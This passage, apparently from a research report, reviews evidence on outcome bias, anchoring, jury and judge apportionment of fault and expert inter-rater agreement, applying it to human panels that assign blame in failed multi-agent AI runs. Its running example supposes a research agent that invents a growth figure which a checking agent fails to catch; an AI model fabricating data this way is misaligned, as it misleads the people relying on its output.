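Some of the strongest evidence on outcome bias comes from anesthesiologists. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) started with 21 real cases in which anesthesia had gone wrong. For each case they wrote a second version that changed only the injury. If the real patient had recovered, the patient in the second version suffered permanent harm, and vice versa. Each of 112 practicing anesthesiologists, unaware of the study's purpose, received one version of every case and rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

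Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28. The ratings were significantly harsher for the worse outcome in 15 of the 21 pairs. This experiment resembles a review of AI failures more closely than a mock trial does, because specialists read a written record alone and judged whether someone had met a professional standard. But each reviewer judged the care as a whole and did not divide the blame among the people in the operating room.

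People judge decisions partly by their outcomes, even when they believe they shouldn't. Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and money gambles to participants, who understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. Participants still rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the decision turned out well. In the gambles, they also rated the thinking as better when the option the person had rejected turned out badly. The participants who were asked said that outcomes should not count.

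How much weight people give to an outcome depends partly on the question they are asked. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) reviews experiments in which people judged how wrong an act was mainly by what the person who did it wanted and believed, but gave much more weight to the result when they assigned blame or punishment. A panel asked how wrong the analyst's decision was may therefore react less to the size of the client's loss than one asked how much the analyst is to blame.

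### When the outcome is evidence

Some scholars think it can be reasonable to consider the outcome when judging what came before it. In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, Hedden describes a juror who hears about a dangerous stretch of railroad and thinks a derailment was more probable because she knows that a train derailed. He argues that evidence usually points towards the truth, so learning that the train derailed gives her some reason to think the evidence pointed to a derailment. The Columbia Law Review article *Hindsight Evidence* says that a bad result can be evidence of a bad decision, but that courts are inconsistent about when to consider it.

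The argument is strongest when the trace shows little of what the agent did. Suppose that half of checking agents are careful and miss 1 false number in 100, while the other half are careless and miss 20 in 100. A panel that knows only that an agent missed a false number should conclude that there is a 95% chance (20 in 21) the agent was careless. If the trace shows every comparison the agent made, the panel can see how careful it was, and the outcome adds much less information.

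This defense does not work for Baron and Hershey's gambles, because luck decided the results and the participants had the relevant information. It might explain a little of the shift in the anesthesiologists' judgments, since a case summary always leaves something out and a permanent injury could be a sign of a lapse that nobody wrote down. But a shift of about 30 points is large for such weak evidence, especially as the researchers had chosen alternative outcomes that were plausible for the same care.

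### From verdicts to shares of fault

Injury severity also affects civil verdicts. Legally, it should affect the damages but not whether the defendant is liable, yet Greene reports that mock jurors used it for both. In one of the two experiments in Bornstein's *From Compassion to Compensation* (1998), claimants with worse injuries won more often on identical evidence of liability, but only to the extent that the injury made participants feel more warmly towards the claimant or more coldly towards the defendant.

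Severity may raise blame without changing how people divide it, because a bias that raises everyone's blame by the same proportion leaves the percentages unchanged. Suppose a reviewer doesn't know about the client's loss and rates fault in the market study at 60 for the research agent, 60 for the checking agent and 30 for the analyst. The shares are 40%, 40% and 20%. If hearing about the loss raises every rating by half, to 90, 90 and 45, the shares stay the same. If it raises only the analyst's rating, from 30 to 60, the analyst's share rises to 33%.

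Hindsight probably affects blame for the analyst more than blame for the research agent. The research agent invented a figure, which was wrong whatever happened next. The analyst is blamed for failing to foresee trouble, and hindsight makes trouble seem more foreseeable than it was. A panel that knows the outcome would therefore probably shift blame towards whoever failed to stop the error.

Feigenson et al. (1997), in *Effect of Blameworthiness and Outcome Severity on Attributions of Responsibility*, did measure shares of fault. Participants decided comparative negligence cases that varied in how blameworthy the injured person was and how bad the injury was. In general, they gave the injured person more of the fault than the facts warranted. The injured person's blameworthiness also affected their judgments more when the injury was severe.

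Severity thus seems to widen the differences between cases. In a hypothetical example, a careless victim might get 10 points more of the fault than a careful one after a mild accident, but 20 points more after a serious one. Averaging answers across cases could hide this bias, because severity may raise careless victims' shares of the fault while lowering other victims' shares or leaving them unchanged.

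Unlike Bornstein, Feigenson and his co-authors found that emotional reactions to the victim did not appear to explain the results. If sympathy drives the effect, it should be weak when an AI system gives a wrong answer on a test task and nobody is hurt. If severity affects judgment in some other way, reviewers could still be harsher on an agent that deleted a company's database than on one that made the same mistake with a spare copy.

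### The pull of a number

In the best-known anchoring experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune, asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, and then asked for their estimate. Guthrie sets that experiment beside several on damages:

| Who answered | What they estimated | Average with the lower number, or none | Average with the higher number, or none |
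|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman's participants | African countries in the UN | Wheel at 10: 25% | Wheel at 65: 45% |
| Mock jurors | Damages for an injury | $100,000 requested: just over $90,000 | $500,000 requested: nearly $300,000 |
| Mock jurors | Damages for infected blood | $100,000 cap on punitive damages: $1.5 million | $50 million cap: $22.6 million |
| 75 judges | Damages for a lost arm | No figure: $808,000 | $10 million demanded in settlement talks: $2.21 million |
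| 116 judges | Damages for lost use of the legs | $75,000 mentioned: $882,000 | No figure: $1.25 million |

The last row comes from the 2001 study. An accident had left an electrician in a wheelchair, and the defendant asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear it. All but two of the judges who ruled on that request rejected it, so they had decided that the figure was far too low. They still awarded 29% less on average than judges who had never seen the figure.

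Even irrelevant numbers can influence judges. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe an experiment in which judges fined a nightclub three times as much when it was called Club 11,866 as when it was called Club 58. In another, German judges changed their sentences in a hypothetical case after a roll of the dice. They find no sign that judges improve with experience or specialization. But they warn that researchers have deliberately looked for judges' failings, and that nobody can estimate from these studies how many real cases are decided wrongly.

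An anchor can affect more than the quantity it refers to. In *The More You Ask For, the More You Get* (1996), Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein found that the sum a claimant requested affected both the amount mock jurors awarded and their judgments of whether the defendant had caused the injury. If reviewers of AI failures behave the same way, a high estimate of the client's loss at the top of the file could make them more confident that a given agent caused the loss.

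None of these experiments showed people a suggested split of fault. The wheel of fortune experiment comes closest, because its participants had to give a percentage. A 55-point difference on the wheel moved their answers by 20 points, or 36% of that difference. If a suggested split had the same proportional effect, a memo giving the analyst 70% of the blame instead of 20% would raise the average answer by about 18 points. The real effect could be smaller, because reviewers have a trace to read, while the participants mostly had to guess. It could also be larger, because a memo from a colleague looks much more informative than a wheel.

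Bail and sentencing decisions are a closer comparison for reviewers who see someone else's answer. According to Rachlinski and Wistrich, judges setting bail said they considered many factors, but their decisions followed the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively. Prosecutors weigh the same factors, so this agreement alone is weak evidence that the judges deferred to them. But in real sentencing cases, recommendations based on mistaken information influenced judges as much as accurate ones did. The judges evidently did not check the recommendations well enough to discount the bad ones.

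Earlier cases can also push answers the other way. Judges in Pennsylvania who had sentenced someone for a very serious crime in the previous nine months gave 25% shorter sentences for less serious crimes than other judges did. Similarly, a reviewer who has just read a trace in which an agent wiped a server may see an invented growth rate as minor. Giving each reviewer the failures in a different random order would not stop this effect, but it would keep the effect from pushing the whole panel the same way on the same case.

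### Which remedies work

In experiments that Kamin and Rachlinski review, hindsight bias did not decrease when researchers warned participants about it, urged them to try harder, made the task more relevant to them or paid them for unbiased answers.

They also tested a remedy. For about half of the students who heard the trial, the judge added a reminder that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways the event could have gone differently. The defense lawyer also asked them to imagine that no flood had come. Of these students, 56.0% found the city liable, compared with 57.7% of those who heard the ordinary trial. Each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. The same kind of calculation as before gives a range for the effect from a 29-point reduction to a 25-point increase.

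Kamin and Rachlinski point out that the students only had to think about alternatives. In the studies where this method had worked, participants had to state reasons why another outcome might have occurred, or list facts that supported it, and even this only reduced the bias. A panel could use the more demanding method by having each reviewer, before blaming a step, write down why it might have looked reasonable when the agent took it.

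Even judges cannot reliably disregard something they have already learned when asked to. Guthrie describes an experiment in which a man sued the maker of a gasoline can that he said had exploded. Some of the judges also read that the company had later sent customers a warning and recall letter, which an earlier judge had ruled inadmissible. None of the judges who were unaware of the letter found the company liable, but 25% of those who had read about it did. Among ordinary jurors, the figure rose from about 9% to 27%. People reviewing an AI failure can easily come across similar information. If they know that the developer rewrote the checking agent's instructions after the failure, they may take the repair as proof of fault.

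The more promising approach is to keep the information from people until they have answered. David Wexler and Robert Schopp proposed letting jurors decide negligence before they learn the outcome. Courts already split some trials into a stage on liability and a stage on damages, and Kamin and Rachlinski cite evidence that this may lower the liability juries assign. But jurors in a split trial still know that someone got hurt. Kamin and Rachlinski think hiding the outcome may be the only complete cure, but that it would be enormously difficult in court.

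### Hiding the outcome of a failed run

It is much easier to hide the ending of a trace. The organizers could show reviewers the market study up to the point where the checking agent passes the draft, and ask whether the agent had done its job. Some traces should come from successful runs, because reviewers who know that every run failed can guess the ending. Half the panel could see the full trace and the other half the shortened one, so that no reviewer sees both versions of a case. The difference between their answers would measure how much the outcome had influenced the reviewers who saw it.

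This works for judging fault but not for every question about a failure. A reviewer must know that the run failed to look for the decisive step, the one whose correction would have reversed the failure. A reviewer who stops at the draft might also take the 14% for an ordinary figure and not notice that it was invented. It therefore makes sense to collect ratings of fault first, then reveal the ending and ask what caused the failure. Reviewers should not be able to change their first answers.

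Reviewers should label a failure before they see any suggested culprit. Showing them an automated attributor's answer and asking them to correct it would save time, but if the answer anchors them, the panel's labels will drift towards those of the program they are supposed to test. Suppose reviewers working alone would name the same agent as the attributor in 50% of failures. If seeing its answer first leads them to accept it in a third of the remaining cases, agreement rises to 67%, although the attributor is no better than before. Kappa among the reviewers would rise as well, so it would not reveal the problem. Having at least some of the reviewers label first would show how much of the agreement came from the anchor.

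## Court records of how fault is divided

The fault percentages that real juries and judges choose determine a payment, unlike mock jurors' answers. Court records cover hundreds of these decisions, so they can reveal habits that an experiment on one accident would miss.

### Juries near the 50% line

Best and Donohue (2012), in *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes*, asked whether juries divide fault differently when a threshold rule applies. They used two government-funded surveys of civil cases that ended in 2001 and 2005, most of them in large counties. Only 902 of the 16,932 cases recorded a share of fault for the claimant. After removing trials without a jury and states with too few cases, they had 823 jury findings. Of these, 388 came from nine states with the pure rule, which reduces damages by the claimant's share of fault, however large. The other 435 came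 from 13 threshold states, where a claimant 50% at fault collects half the damages but one 51% at fault collects nothing.

| Claimant's share of fault | Findings in pure states | Findings in threshold states |
|---|---|---|
| 0–39% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| 40–49% | 12.1% | 19.5% |
| Exactly 50% | 16.0% | 20.9% |
| 51–100% | 21.9% | 7.6% |

Juries in threshold states assigned the claimant more than 50% of the fault about a third as often as juries in states without a threshold. The gap grew when Best and Donohue adjusted for the type of claim, the parties and the makeup of each state's population. After the adjustment, a claimant in a threshold state was 21.5 percentage points less likely to be assigned more than 50% of the fault, 12.0 points more likely to be assigned 40–49%, and 12.9 points more likely to be assigned exactly 50%.

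Best and Donohue conclude that juries adjust their percentages to reach a result. A jury that thinks a claimant is 55% to blame, and knows the claimant would then get no money, writes down 50% or 45% instead. Lawyers call this nullification, a jury's refusal to apply a rule it finds unfair. If Best and Donohue are right, 50% on a verdict form in a threshold state may not be what the jury believed.

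Juries did not seem to compensate by awarding lower damages. If every claim in the data had been worth $100, the average claimant would have collected $63.69 in the threshold states and $60.81 in the pure ones. The threshold rule may cost insurers and companies slightly more than the pure rule, although they have generally favored it.

Juries put the claimant's share of fault above 75% in 9.0% of cases in the pure states but only 3.4% in the threshold states. Best and Donohue had predicted similar rates, because a jury should have little sympathy left for a claimant so much at fault. They think the main reason for the difference is that such claimants rarely go to trial where a threshold applies.

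### How settlement selects cases

Most injury claims never reach a verdict. The two sides compare a settlement with what they expect from a trial, and a threshold changes that expectation. Suppose a claimant has lost $100,000 and thinks a jury is equally likely to put her share of fault at 40% or 60%. In a pure state she would collect $60,000 or $40,000, an average of $50,000. In a threshold state she would collect $60,000 or nothing, an average of $30,000. If a trial would cost her $35,000, she would go to court only in the pure state. Threshold states would therefore have fewer findings above 50% even if juries everywhere judged alike.

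Best and Donohue reply that selection can't explain the extra findings between 40% and 50%, because claimants and their lawyers can't predict a jury's figure that precisely. Their reply is weakened by the fact that the percentages in each column sum to 100, so if the most blameworthy claimants stay away, the percentages in the other rows must rise. A fairer comparison leaves out every finding above 50%. Of the remaining findings, 36% in the pure states and 44% in the threshold states are between 40% and 50%. By a standard calculation, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. Some adjustment by juries is still the better explanation, particularly since claimants near 50% also have more reason to settle in a threshold state, but selection could account for much of the pattern.

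Wisconsin is the only state in the sample that clearly forbids judges to tell juries about the threshold. If knowledge of the threshold is what matters, its juries should resemble those in the pure states. But only one of its 28 juries put the claimant's share of fault above 50%, compared with the six expected from the rate in the pure states. Best and Donohue suggest that the jurors knew about the threshold anyway, though settlement would produce the same result even if none of them did.

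Selection also affects how much disagreement the records contain. When both sides expect the same division of fault, they have little reason to pay for a trial. Cases that reach a jury are probably harder to judge than those that settle, so even a perfect measure of disagreement at trial might overstate disagreement about accidents in general.

### Telling jurors what their percentages do

Lawyers have argued for decades about whether jurors should know the consequences of the percentages of fault they assign. Opponents say that a jury's job is to find facts, and that sympathy will distort its findings if jurors know the consequences. The law professor Lars Noah wrote that telling jurors about the threshold invites them to "cook the numbers". Supporters reply that dividing fault is partly a moral judgment, which people can't make sensibly without knowing what follows from it, and that uninformed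 jurors will guess at the consequences and may guess wrong.

*The Effect of Lifting the Blindfold From Civil Juries* (Leibman, Bennett and Fetter, 1998) traces how several states decided whether to tell jurors the legal effect of their answers. Wisconsin's courts had ruled by 1907 that judges must not. The state later adopted comparative negligence, but claimants who were 50% at fault recovered nothing. Uninformed juries often split the fault evenly, presumably thinking this a fair compromise, and so left the claimant with nothing. Wisconsin raised the threshold to 51% but still did not let judges tell jurors about it. In Colorado, an appeals court decided in 1974 that jurors should know, the state's supreme court disagreed, and the legislature then sided with the appeals court. Illinois prohibited judges from telling jurors in 1995, as part of a law to reduce the cost of lawsuits, but its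 supreme court struck that law down two years later. Most states now allow or require judges to tell the jury.

Leibman and colleagues also ran an experiment, for which they filmed a four-hour trial based on a real crash in Indiana. A 16-year-old driver named Dawn had pulled out in front of a pizza company's truck and suffered severe brain damage. After watching the film, 489 students deliberated in juries of six or seven and divided fault among Dawn, the company and the State of Indiana, which was responsible for the dangerous junction. The researchers told 45 juries that Dawn would get no money if her share was above 50%, and didn't mention a threshold to the other 39.

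The uninformed juries gave the two defendants 34.4% of the fault between them, and the informed juries gave them 44.0%. The whole increase went to the company, whose share rose from 16.3% to 29.3%. The state's share fell slightly, but chance could explain the drop. The crash was the same in both versions, so the information about the threshold changed the answers. The informed juries heard about the threshold from both the judge and Dawn's lawyer, who mentioned it in his closing arguments. About 38% of the informed jurors agreed that the information had influenced them to give the defendants more of the fault.

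About 40% of the informed juries awarded Dawn money, compared with about 30% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. When informed juries did award money, they gave less, averaging $2.6 million instead of $3.2 million. The smaller awards offset the higher rate of awards, so both groups averaged close to $1 million when juries that awarded nothing were included. Best and Donohue found no such offset in court records, but selection could have hidden it there.

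There is a good case for telling jurors how their division of fault affects the payment, because a verdict has to produce a payment that people can accept. A panel that supplies ground truth doesn't decide a payment. If a company retires any agent that receives more than half the blame for a failure, reviewers who find the agent useful may give it 45% to keep it in use. Whoever runs the panel should therefore not tell reviewers about that policy.

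### San Francisco under two rules

In 1975 California's supreme court replaced contributory negligence with the pure comparative rule. Shanley (1985), in *Comparative Negligence and Jury Behavior*, used the change to compare San Francisco County juries under the two rules. He analyzed 675 car accident trials from the 1970s, about half under each rule.

If juries had strictly followed both laws, every partly negligent claimant who could otherwise have won would have gone from receiving nothing to receiving a proportional share. Juries did not strictly follow either law, so the actual effect on awards was smaller, though still larger than experts at the time expected. It was probably smaller partly because juries under the old rule were already paying some claimants they thought partly to blame. According to Best and Donohue, a New York judge wrote in 1970 that "every trial lawyer knows" this.

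They also cite a 1985 study by James Hammitt, Stephen Carroll and Daniel Relles, who examined awards in one jurisdiction with comparative negligence. Partly negligent claimants received less than blameless ones even before the court reduced their awards. This would be consistent with double discounting in real verdicts, but the blameless claimants could also have had worse injuries.

### How English judges choose a reduction

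In England and Wales, a judge usually decides contributory negligence cases alone. The law sets no threshold for the claimant's fault, and the judge reduces the damages by whatever share is "just and equitable". Goudkamp and Nolan, in *Contributory Negligence in the Twenty-First Century*, collected every trial decision on contributory negligence from 2000 to 2014 that they could find electronically, covering 368 claims. Judges found the claimant partly at fault in 221 of them, or 60%, and reduced the damages by 40.5% on average.

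The reductions cluster heavily:

| Reduction | Number of claims |
|---|---|
| 50% | 43 |
| 25% | 27 |
| One-third | 27 |
| 20% | 22 |
| 15% | 15 |
| 40% | 15 |
| 75% | 13 |
| 60% | 12 |
| Two-thirds | 11 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 30% | 9 |
| 80% | 5 |

Reductions of a half, a third or a quarter make up 44% of the total. Only one judge chose a figure between 41% and 49%, and it was 45%. Votruba's mock jurors also preferred round numbers, and the judges' figures show that the habit is not limited to amateurs or invented cases. It also appears where no legal threshold gives a reason to stop at 50%. English judges chose exactly 50% in 19% of their reductions, and American juries under the pure rule chose it in 16% of their findings.

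Judges round to so few values that two reductions drawn at random from different English cases would be identical about 10% of the time. A study that counted exact matches between panelists would have to allow for such chance matches. Rounding also hides some small differences of opinion and exaggerates others. Two judges who privately think 27% and 31% might write 25% and one-third, which doubles the gap between them.

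The sample has too few decisions from the county courts, which hear most of these cases but seldom publish their judgments. Goudkamp and Nolan also found some trial decisions only through a later appeal or a law reporter's summary. The average reduction was 46% in those decisions and 35% in the ones they could read directly, so they think the 40.5% figure may be slightly too high.

### What appeals add

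In *Sabir v Osei-Kwabena*, a judgment held by The National Archives (2015), the English Court of Appeal explained that it respects differing views within reasonable limits. It changes a division of fault only if the trial judge weighed the wrong considerations or reached a figure that was not reasonably open to him. A decision to uphold a figure of 25% therefore does not show that the appeal court would have chosen 25% itself.

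Goudkamp and Nolan studied 112 claims that reached the Court of Appeal between 2000 and 2015. According to Oxford Law Faculty's *Contributory negligence on appeal* (2017), 56% of the appeals concerned the size of the reduction in damages, and the rest concerned whether the claimant was at fault. The court was less likely to change the size of the reduction than to overturn a finding on fault. *Contributory negligence in the Court of Appeal* (2018) reports that the court still changed the size in 44% of the appeals about it in road-accident claims and 38% of those in claims against employers.

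Those rates are high for a court that defers to trial judges, but they come from a small and unusual group of cases. Litigants need permission to appeal and generally get it only if they have a real prospect of success. The average reduction at trial in the appealed claims was 52%, compared with 40.5% in the trial study. These cases don't show that four in ten of all divisions are mistaken, or that the divisions nobody appealed are sound.

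One Scottish case shows how far experienced judges can differ. A 13-year-old girl got off a school bus and ran into the road behind it, where a car hit her. According to the case summary *Child not entirely free of responsibility*, the trial judge held her 90% responsible, which left her with 10% of her damages. The first appeal court reduced her share of the blame to 70%, according to *Contributory Negligence and Apportionment* (2016). The Law Society of Scotland's *Supreme Court hands down judgment in Jackson (Appellant) v Murray* reports that the UK Supreme Court then awarded her 50% of her damages, with two of the five judges dissenting.

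The Supreme Court wrote in its press summary, held by The National Archives, "There is no demonstrably correct apportionment." This is a serious problem for treating a judge's percentage as ground truth. However, the case is poor evidence of how often judges disagree, because it reached the highest court only through repeated disagreement. Each appeal court also knew the previous figure, which may have kept its own figure closer to it than an independent judgment would have been.

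### When a judge and a jury hear the same trial

Comparing jury trials with trials by judge alone does not show whether judges and juries agree. *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases* points out that litigants choose between a judge and a jury, so the two groups of cases differ. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel avoided this problem in *The American Jury* (1966) by asking trial judges how they would have decided the cases their juries were hearing.

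In civil trials, judge and jury agreed on liability a little under four-fifths of the time. If both sided with claimants in about half of the cases, they would agree half the time by chance, and kappa would be just under 0.6. That is respectable, given that trials are often close on liability. Kalven and Zeisel asked the judges to answer before the jury returned, but did not check that they had. Some later researchers who used the method asked judges whether they had done so, since a judge who already knows the verdict may be influenced by it.

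These studies compared judges and juries on which side should win. None appears to have compared how they divided fault, although that would take only one more question on the judge's form. Agreement on liability doesn't show that they would divide fault the same way. If a judge puts the claimant's share of fault at 10% and a jury puts it at 45%, they agree that the defendant is liable but disagree about more than a third of the damages.

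### One case, one panel

In 2025, a Florida jury assigned the carmaker Tesla a third of the fault for a fatal crash. Courts normally try a case once, so that figure is a single answer, as is each figure in the large sets of records.

The English reductions have a standard deviation of about 20 points. Some of that spread comes from differences in how careless the claimants were, and some from differences in how judges would treat the same claimant. The records show only the total spread, so the same reductions could come from judges with an intraclass correlation of 1 or of 0.

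Averages for different kinds of claim have the same weakness. The average reduction was 31% in claims against employers, 42% in road accidents and 51% in claims against the occupiers of premises. Goudkamp and Nolan think judges are probably more sympathetic to injured employees. But a reduction depends on both parties' conduct, so employers may have behaved worse than the other defendants.

In Leibman and colleagues' experiment, dozens of juries divided fault in the same case, so it allows an estimate of how much juries differ on a single case, which the court records don't. The test statistics imply that the defendants' combined share had a standard deviation of about 19 points among juries given the same instructions. Two such juries would typically differ by about 27 points. If English judges varied that much on a single case, the intraclass correlation for their reductions would be about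 0.1.

The judges probably do better than that, because they have training and know how other courts have decided similar cases, while the jurors were students. Leibman and colleagues also deliberately chose a crash on which reasonable jurors could disagree. Even so, 19 points is a large spread for groups that had watched four hours of evidence and talked until they agreed on a figure. The spread for averages of six of Votruba's participants was only 11 points, although they were judging a different and much simpler accident.

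## How well expert reviewers agree on the cause of an accident

Most jurors have no training in the work they judge, which could explain some of their disagreement. Physicians who review patient records and officers who investigate plane crashes are trained in the work they judge, and researchers in both fields have had several experts judge the same case separately, which courts almost never do.

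### Finding harm in patient records

Researchers who study patient safety count *adverse events*, which are injuries caused at least in part by medical care. Illness alone can cause the same injuries, so a physician has to read the patient's record and judge whether care contributed. The physician answers a fixed set of questions but relies on personal judgment, much as someone reviewing a failed AI run would.

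Localio and colleagues (1996), in *Identifying adverse events caused by medical care*, compared 7,533 pairs of such reviews by 127 physicians, who worked independently on records from 51 hospitals and other inpatient facilities in New York State. In 971 pairs (12.9%), the two physicians disagreed completely about whether an adverse event had occurred. Both found one in only 757 pairs (10%). The share of records in which a physician saw at least slight evidence of an adverse event also varied among physicians, from 9.9% to 43.7%, even after a statistical adjustment.

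Agreement was highest for wound infections and lowest for missed diagnoses and missing treatment. To judge a missed diagnosis, a reviewer has to imagine what a competent physician would have done. The market study has the same problem. The research agent's invented figure appears in the trace, but the lapses of the checking agent and the analyst were omissions. Experts may therefore agree less about who should have caught an error than about who made it.

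Thomas and colleagues (2002) compared three independent reviews of 500 records. Kappa was 0.40 to 0.41 on whether an adverse event had occurred, but only 0.19 to 0.23 on whether negligence had caused one. Agreement was roughly half as high when reviewers had to judge fault as well as cause. Some of that drop may be because negligence is rare, which can lower kappa.

*Peer review of the quality of care* also found that reviewers judged results more reliably than conduct. Five measures of how patients fared had reliabilities above 0.40, but no measure of how clinicians had managed them did. Reviewers had trouble telling well-managed cases from badly managed ones, some were consistently harsher than others, and physicians' ratings differed systematically from nurse practitioners'. *Health Care Quality*, a summary of US government-funded research, reports that physicians and nurses who read the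 same records agreed on the quality of care only a little more often than chance would predict. The choice of panel members can therefore affect the answer. A panel of software engineers might assess the market study differently from a panel of market analysts, even if the members of each panel agreed with one another.

### Thirty physicians, 319 cases

Most of these studies had two or three reviews of each record, but Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, had 30 physicians each rate the same 319 cases, in which patients had fared badly after leaving the hospital. After standard training, the physicians rated how far medical care had caused each outcome on a six-point scale, and a rating of four or more counted as an adverse event.

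Individual physicians found adverse events in between 7% and 68% of the cases. All 30 agreed that seven of the cases were not adverse events, but they never all agreed that a case was one. The median kappa between two physicians was 0.26, and some pairs agreed slightly less often than chance would predict. Years in practice, experience reviewing records and having been sued did not predict how often a physician found adverse events.

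Forster and colleagues also estimated how many reviewers are needed to be confident about a case. They used latent class analysis, which identifies the two hidden groups of cases that best explain the reviewers' answers. They estimated that an average reviewer detects 64% of true adverse events and correctly clears 83% of the other cases. If three such reviewers all find an adverse event, the probability that they are right is above 95%.

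The same method also estimates a probability above 99% that a case is an adverse event even when only 14 of the 30 physicians call it one. The calculation assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent and that the two hidden groups really are adverse events and everything else. If many physicians shared a mistaken belief, such as that a certain drug causes falls, cases involving that drug could end up in the wrong group, and the estimate would still look very certain.

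An older study, *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), is more favorable. In it, 42 anesthesiologists reviewed 48 reports and agreed more than chance would predict on whether the care was appropriate and whether there had been human error. Chance alone would produce that much agreement less than once in 10,000 times. But with so many reviewers and reports, even weak agreement would give a result like this, so it doesn't show that two anesthesiologists would usually agree.

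### Matching totals, different cases

Reviewers who disagree about individual cases can still produce similar totals. In a 2001 study by Hayward and Hofer, physicians estimated that better care could have prevented 6% of hospital deaths. A critic in the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation newsletter (APSF, 2001) noted that this was remarkably close to the 8% in an earlier study, and took the similarity as support for both figures. The critic also suspected that some of the physicians wanted to show that the problem was smaller than people said, because the earlier figures had embarrassed the profession.

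Similar totals are weak evidence that the reviewers were right about particular patients. Two panels could each blame the checking agent for 8 of 100 AI failures without choosing any of the same eight. Those totals might be enough for a company that only wants to know how often its checking agent fails, but a benchmark needs the right label on each failure. Totals can also depend on how researchers combine the reviewers' answers. Thomas and colleagues found that the rates of adverse events and negligence changed substantially depending on how many reviewers had to agree and how confident they had to be.

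### What discussion does to agreement

When reviewers disagree, organizers often ask them to discuss the case. One reviewer may have overlooked a laboratory result that the other noticed, and sharing it should bring both closer to the right answer. If so, physicians who discuss the same case in separate groups should also agree more with each other afterward, because the facts of the case are the same for every group.

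Hofer and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in 2000. Thirteen physicians made 741 reviews of the records of 95 hospital patients with severe adverse events related to abnormal laboratory results, such as dangerously low potassium or kidney failure. Each physician first worked alone, rating how far medical care had caused the event and how good the care before it had been. The physicians then met in pairs, cleared up factual discrepancies, discussed their differences and rated the record again. The researchers measured reliability between the two members of a pair and between physicians in different pairs:

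| Rating | Who was compared | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether care caused the event | Members of the same pair | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Whether care caused the event | Physicians in different pairs | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Quality of care | Members of the same pair | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Quality of care | Physicians in different pairs | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Discussing a record made partners agree much more with each other but hardly more with other reviewers. Hofer and colleagues called this improvement in agreement illusory. Partners agreed more than strangers even before they discussed a record, presumably because they had learned each other's standards from earlier records.

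After discussion, physicians had mostly replaced their own opinions with their pair's opinion, as the four figures for each rating show. Reliability between pairs is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between patients. The extra reliability within pairs comes from views that two partners share with each other but not with other physicians. The rest of the variation comes from individual views, which made up 54% of it for the rating of cause before discussion and 29% afterwards. Of that 25-point drop, 21 points went to partners' shared views and only 4 to differences between patients. For quality of care, 20 of the 23 points went to partners' shared views.

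Suppose a researcher can afford two physicians per record and averages their ratings. If the two have never worked together and don't discuss the record, the reliability of their average for cause is 2 × 0.36/(1 + 0.36), or 0.53. If they are partners who have discussed the record, a similar calculation gives 0.47. For quality of care, the figures are 0.25 without discussion and 0.22 with it. These differences are too small to show that discussion does harm, but they give no reason to pay physicians for the time it takes.

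Many more physicians would be needed for a dependable average. Rearranging the Spearman-Brown formula gives the number of reviewers that raises a single reviewer's reliability r to a target R:

number of reviewers = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

For quality of care, r was 0.14 before discussion, so a panel would need 25 physicians to reach a reliability of 0.8 (0.8 × 0.86/(0.14 × 0.2) = 24.6). For cause, where r was 0.36, it would need eight. Even a panel of 25 would not remove a bias that all its members share. Caplan and colleagues' anesthesiologists, for example, judged the same care more harshly when the injury was permanent.

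### Labels that come from a discussion

Hofer's result matters for any *consensus label*, the single answer reviewers settle on after discussing their differences. In *Prevalence of Adverse Events in Mexico* (2026), a second reviewer checked 35 records. Kappa was initially 0.59, and agreement rose to 100% after the reviewers looked at the records together more closely. In *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization*, kappa between three reviewers ranged from 0.14 to 0.33 at first, and from 0.62 to 0.76 after they rated their cases again.

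In these two studies, only the figures from before discussion describe independent judgments. The later figures show that the reviewers settled their differences, but they may have done so by finding the right answer, compromising or deferring to a more confident colleague. To measure how reliable a consensus label is, researchers would need to have a second group discuss the same cases separately, then compare the two groups' labels. The same applies when annotators settle on one label for an AI trace.

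Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, came close to this test with a Dutch hospital committee that reviews the records of patients who have died. One specialist studies each record and presents it to at least three colleagues, and the committee decides together. The researchers had the committee judge 50 of its old cases again without seeing its earlier decisions. Kappa between the two rounds was 0.64 on whether an adverse event had occurred, far above Hofer's 0.40. But as Klein and colleagues acknowledge, the same committee judged the cases both times, whereas Hofer compared different pairs. The committee was fairly consistent with itself, but another hospital's committee might be just as consistent and reach different conclusions.

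The committee was less consistent about whether an adverse event had been preventable. Of the 23 events compared, it called 17 potentially preventable in the first round but only 11 in the second, and kappa was 0.32. When a different specialist presented the case the second time, kappa was 0.03, so the presenter may have strongly influenced the committee. However, that figure comes from only about a dozen cases, and its confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.55.

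The committee counted an adverse event as preventable if, looking back, some measure could have stopped it. AI researchers ask a similar question when they look for a decisive step, since both judgments require reviewers to imagine a different course of events. Klein and colleagues blame the poor agreement on the lack of a clear definition, because their committee had no strict rules about which measures counted.

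Discussion may not produce agreement if people can answer privately afterwards. *Anonymous group peer review in surgery morbidity and mortality conference* describes meetings at which surgeons discuss cases that went badly. About 49 people gave anonymous opinions on each of 22 cases. On average, half of them identified a problem with the quality of care, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points between cases. Two randomly chosen participants would therefore have agreed about 60% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.2. Trainees were more likely than senior surgeons to identify a problem with the physician's care, but senior surgeons were more likely to rate the care as controversial or inappropriate.

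### Classifying the causes of plane crashes

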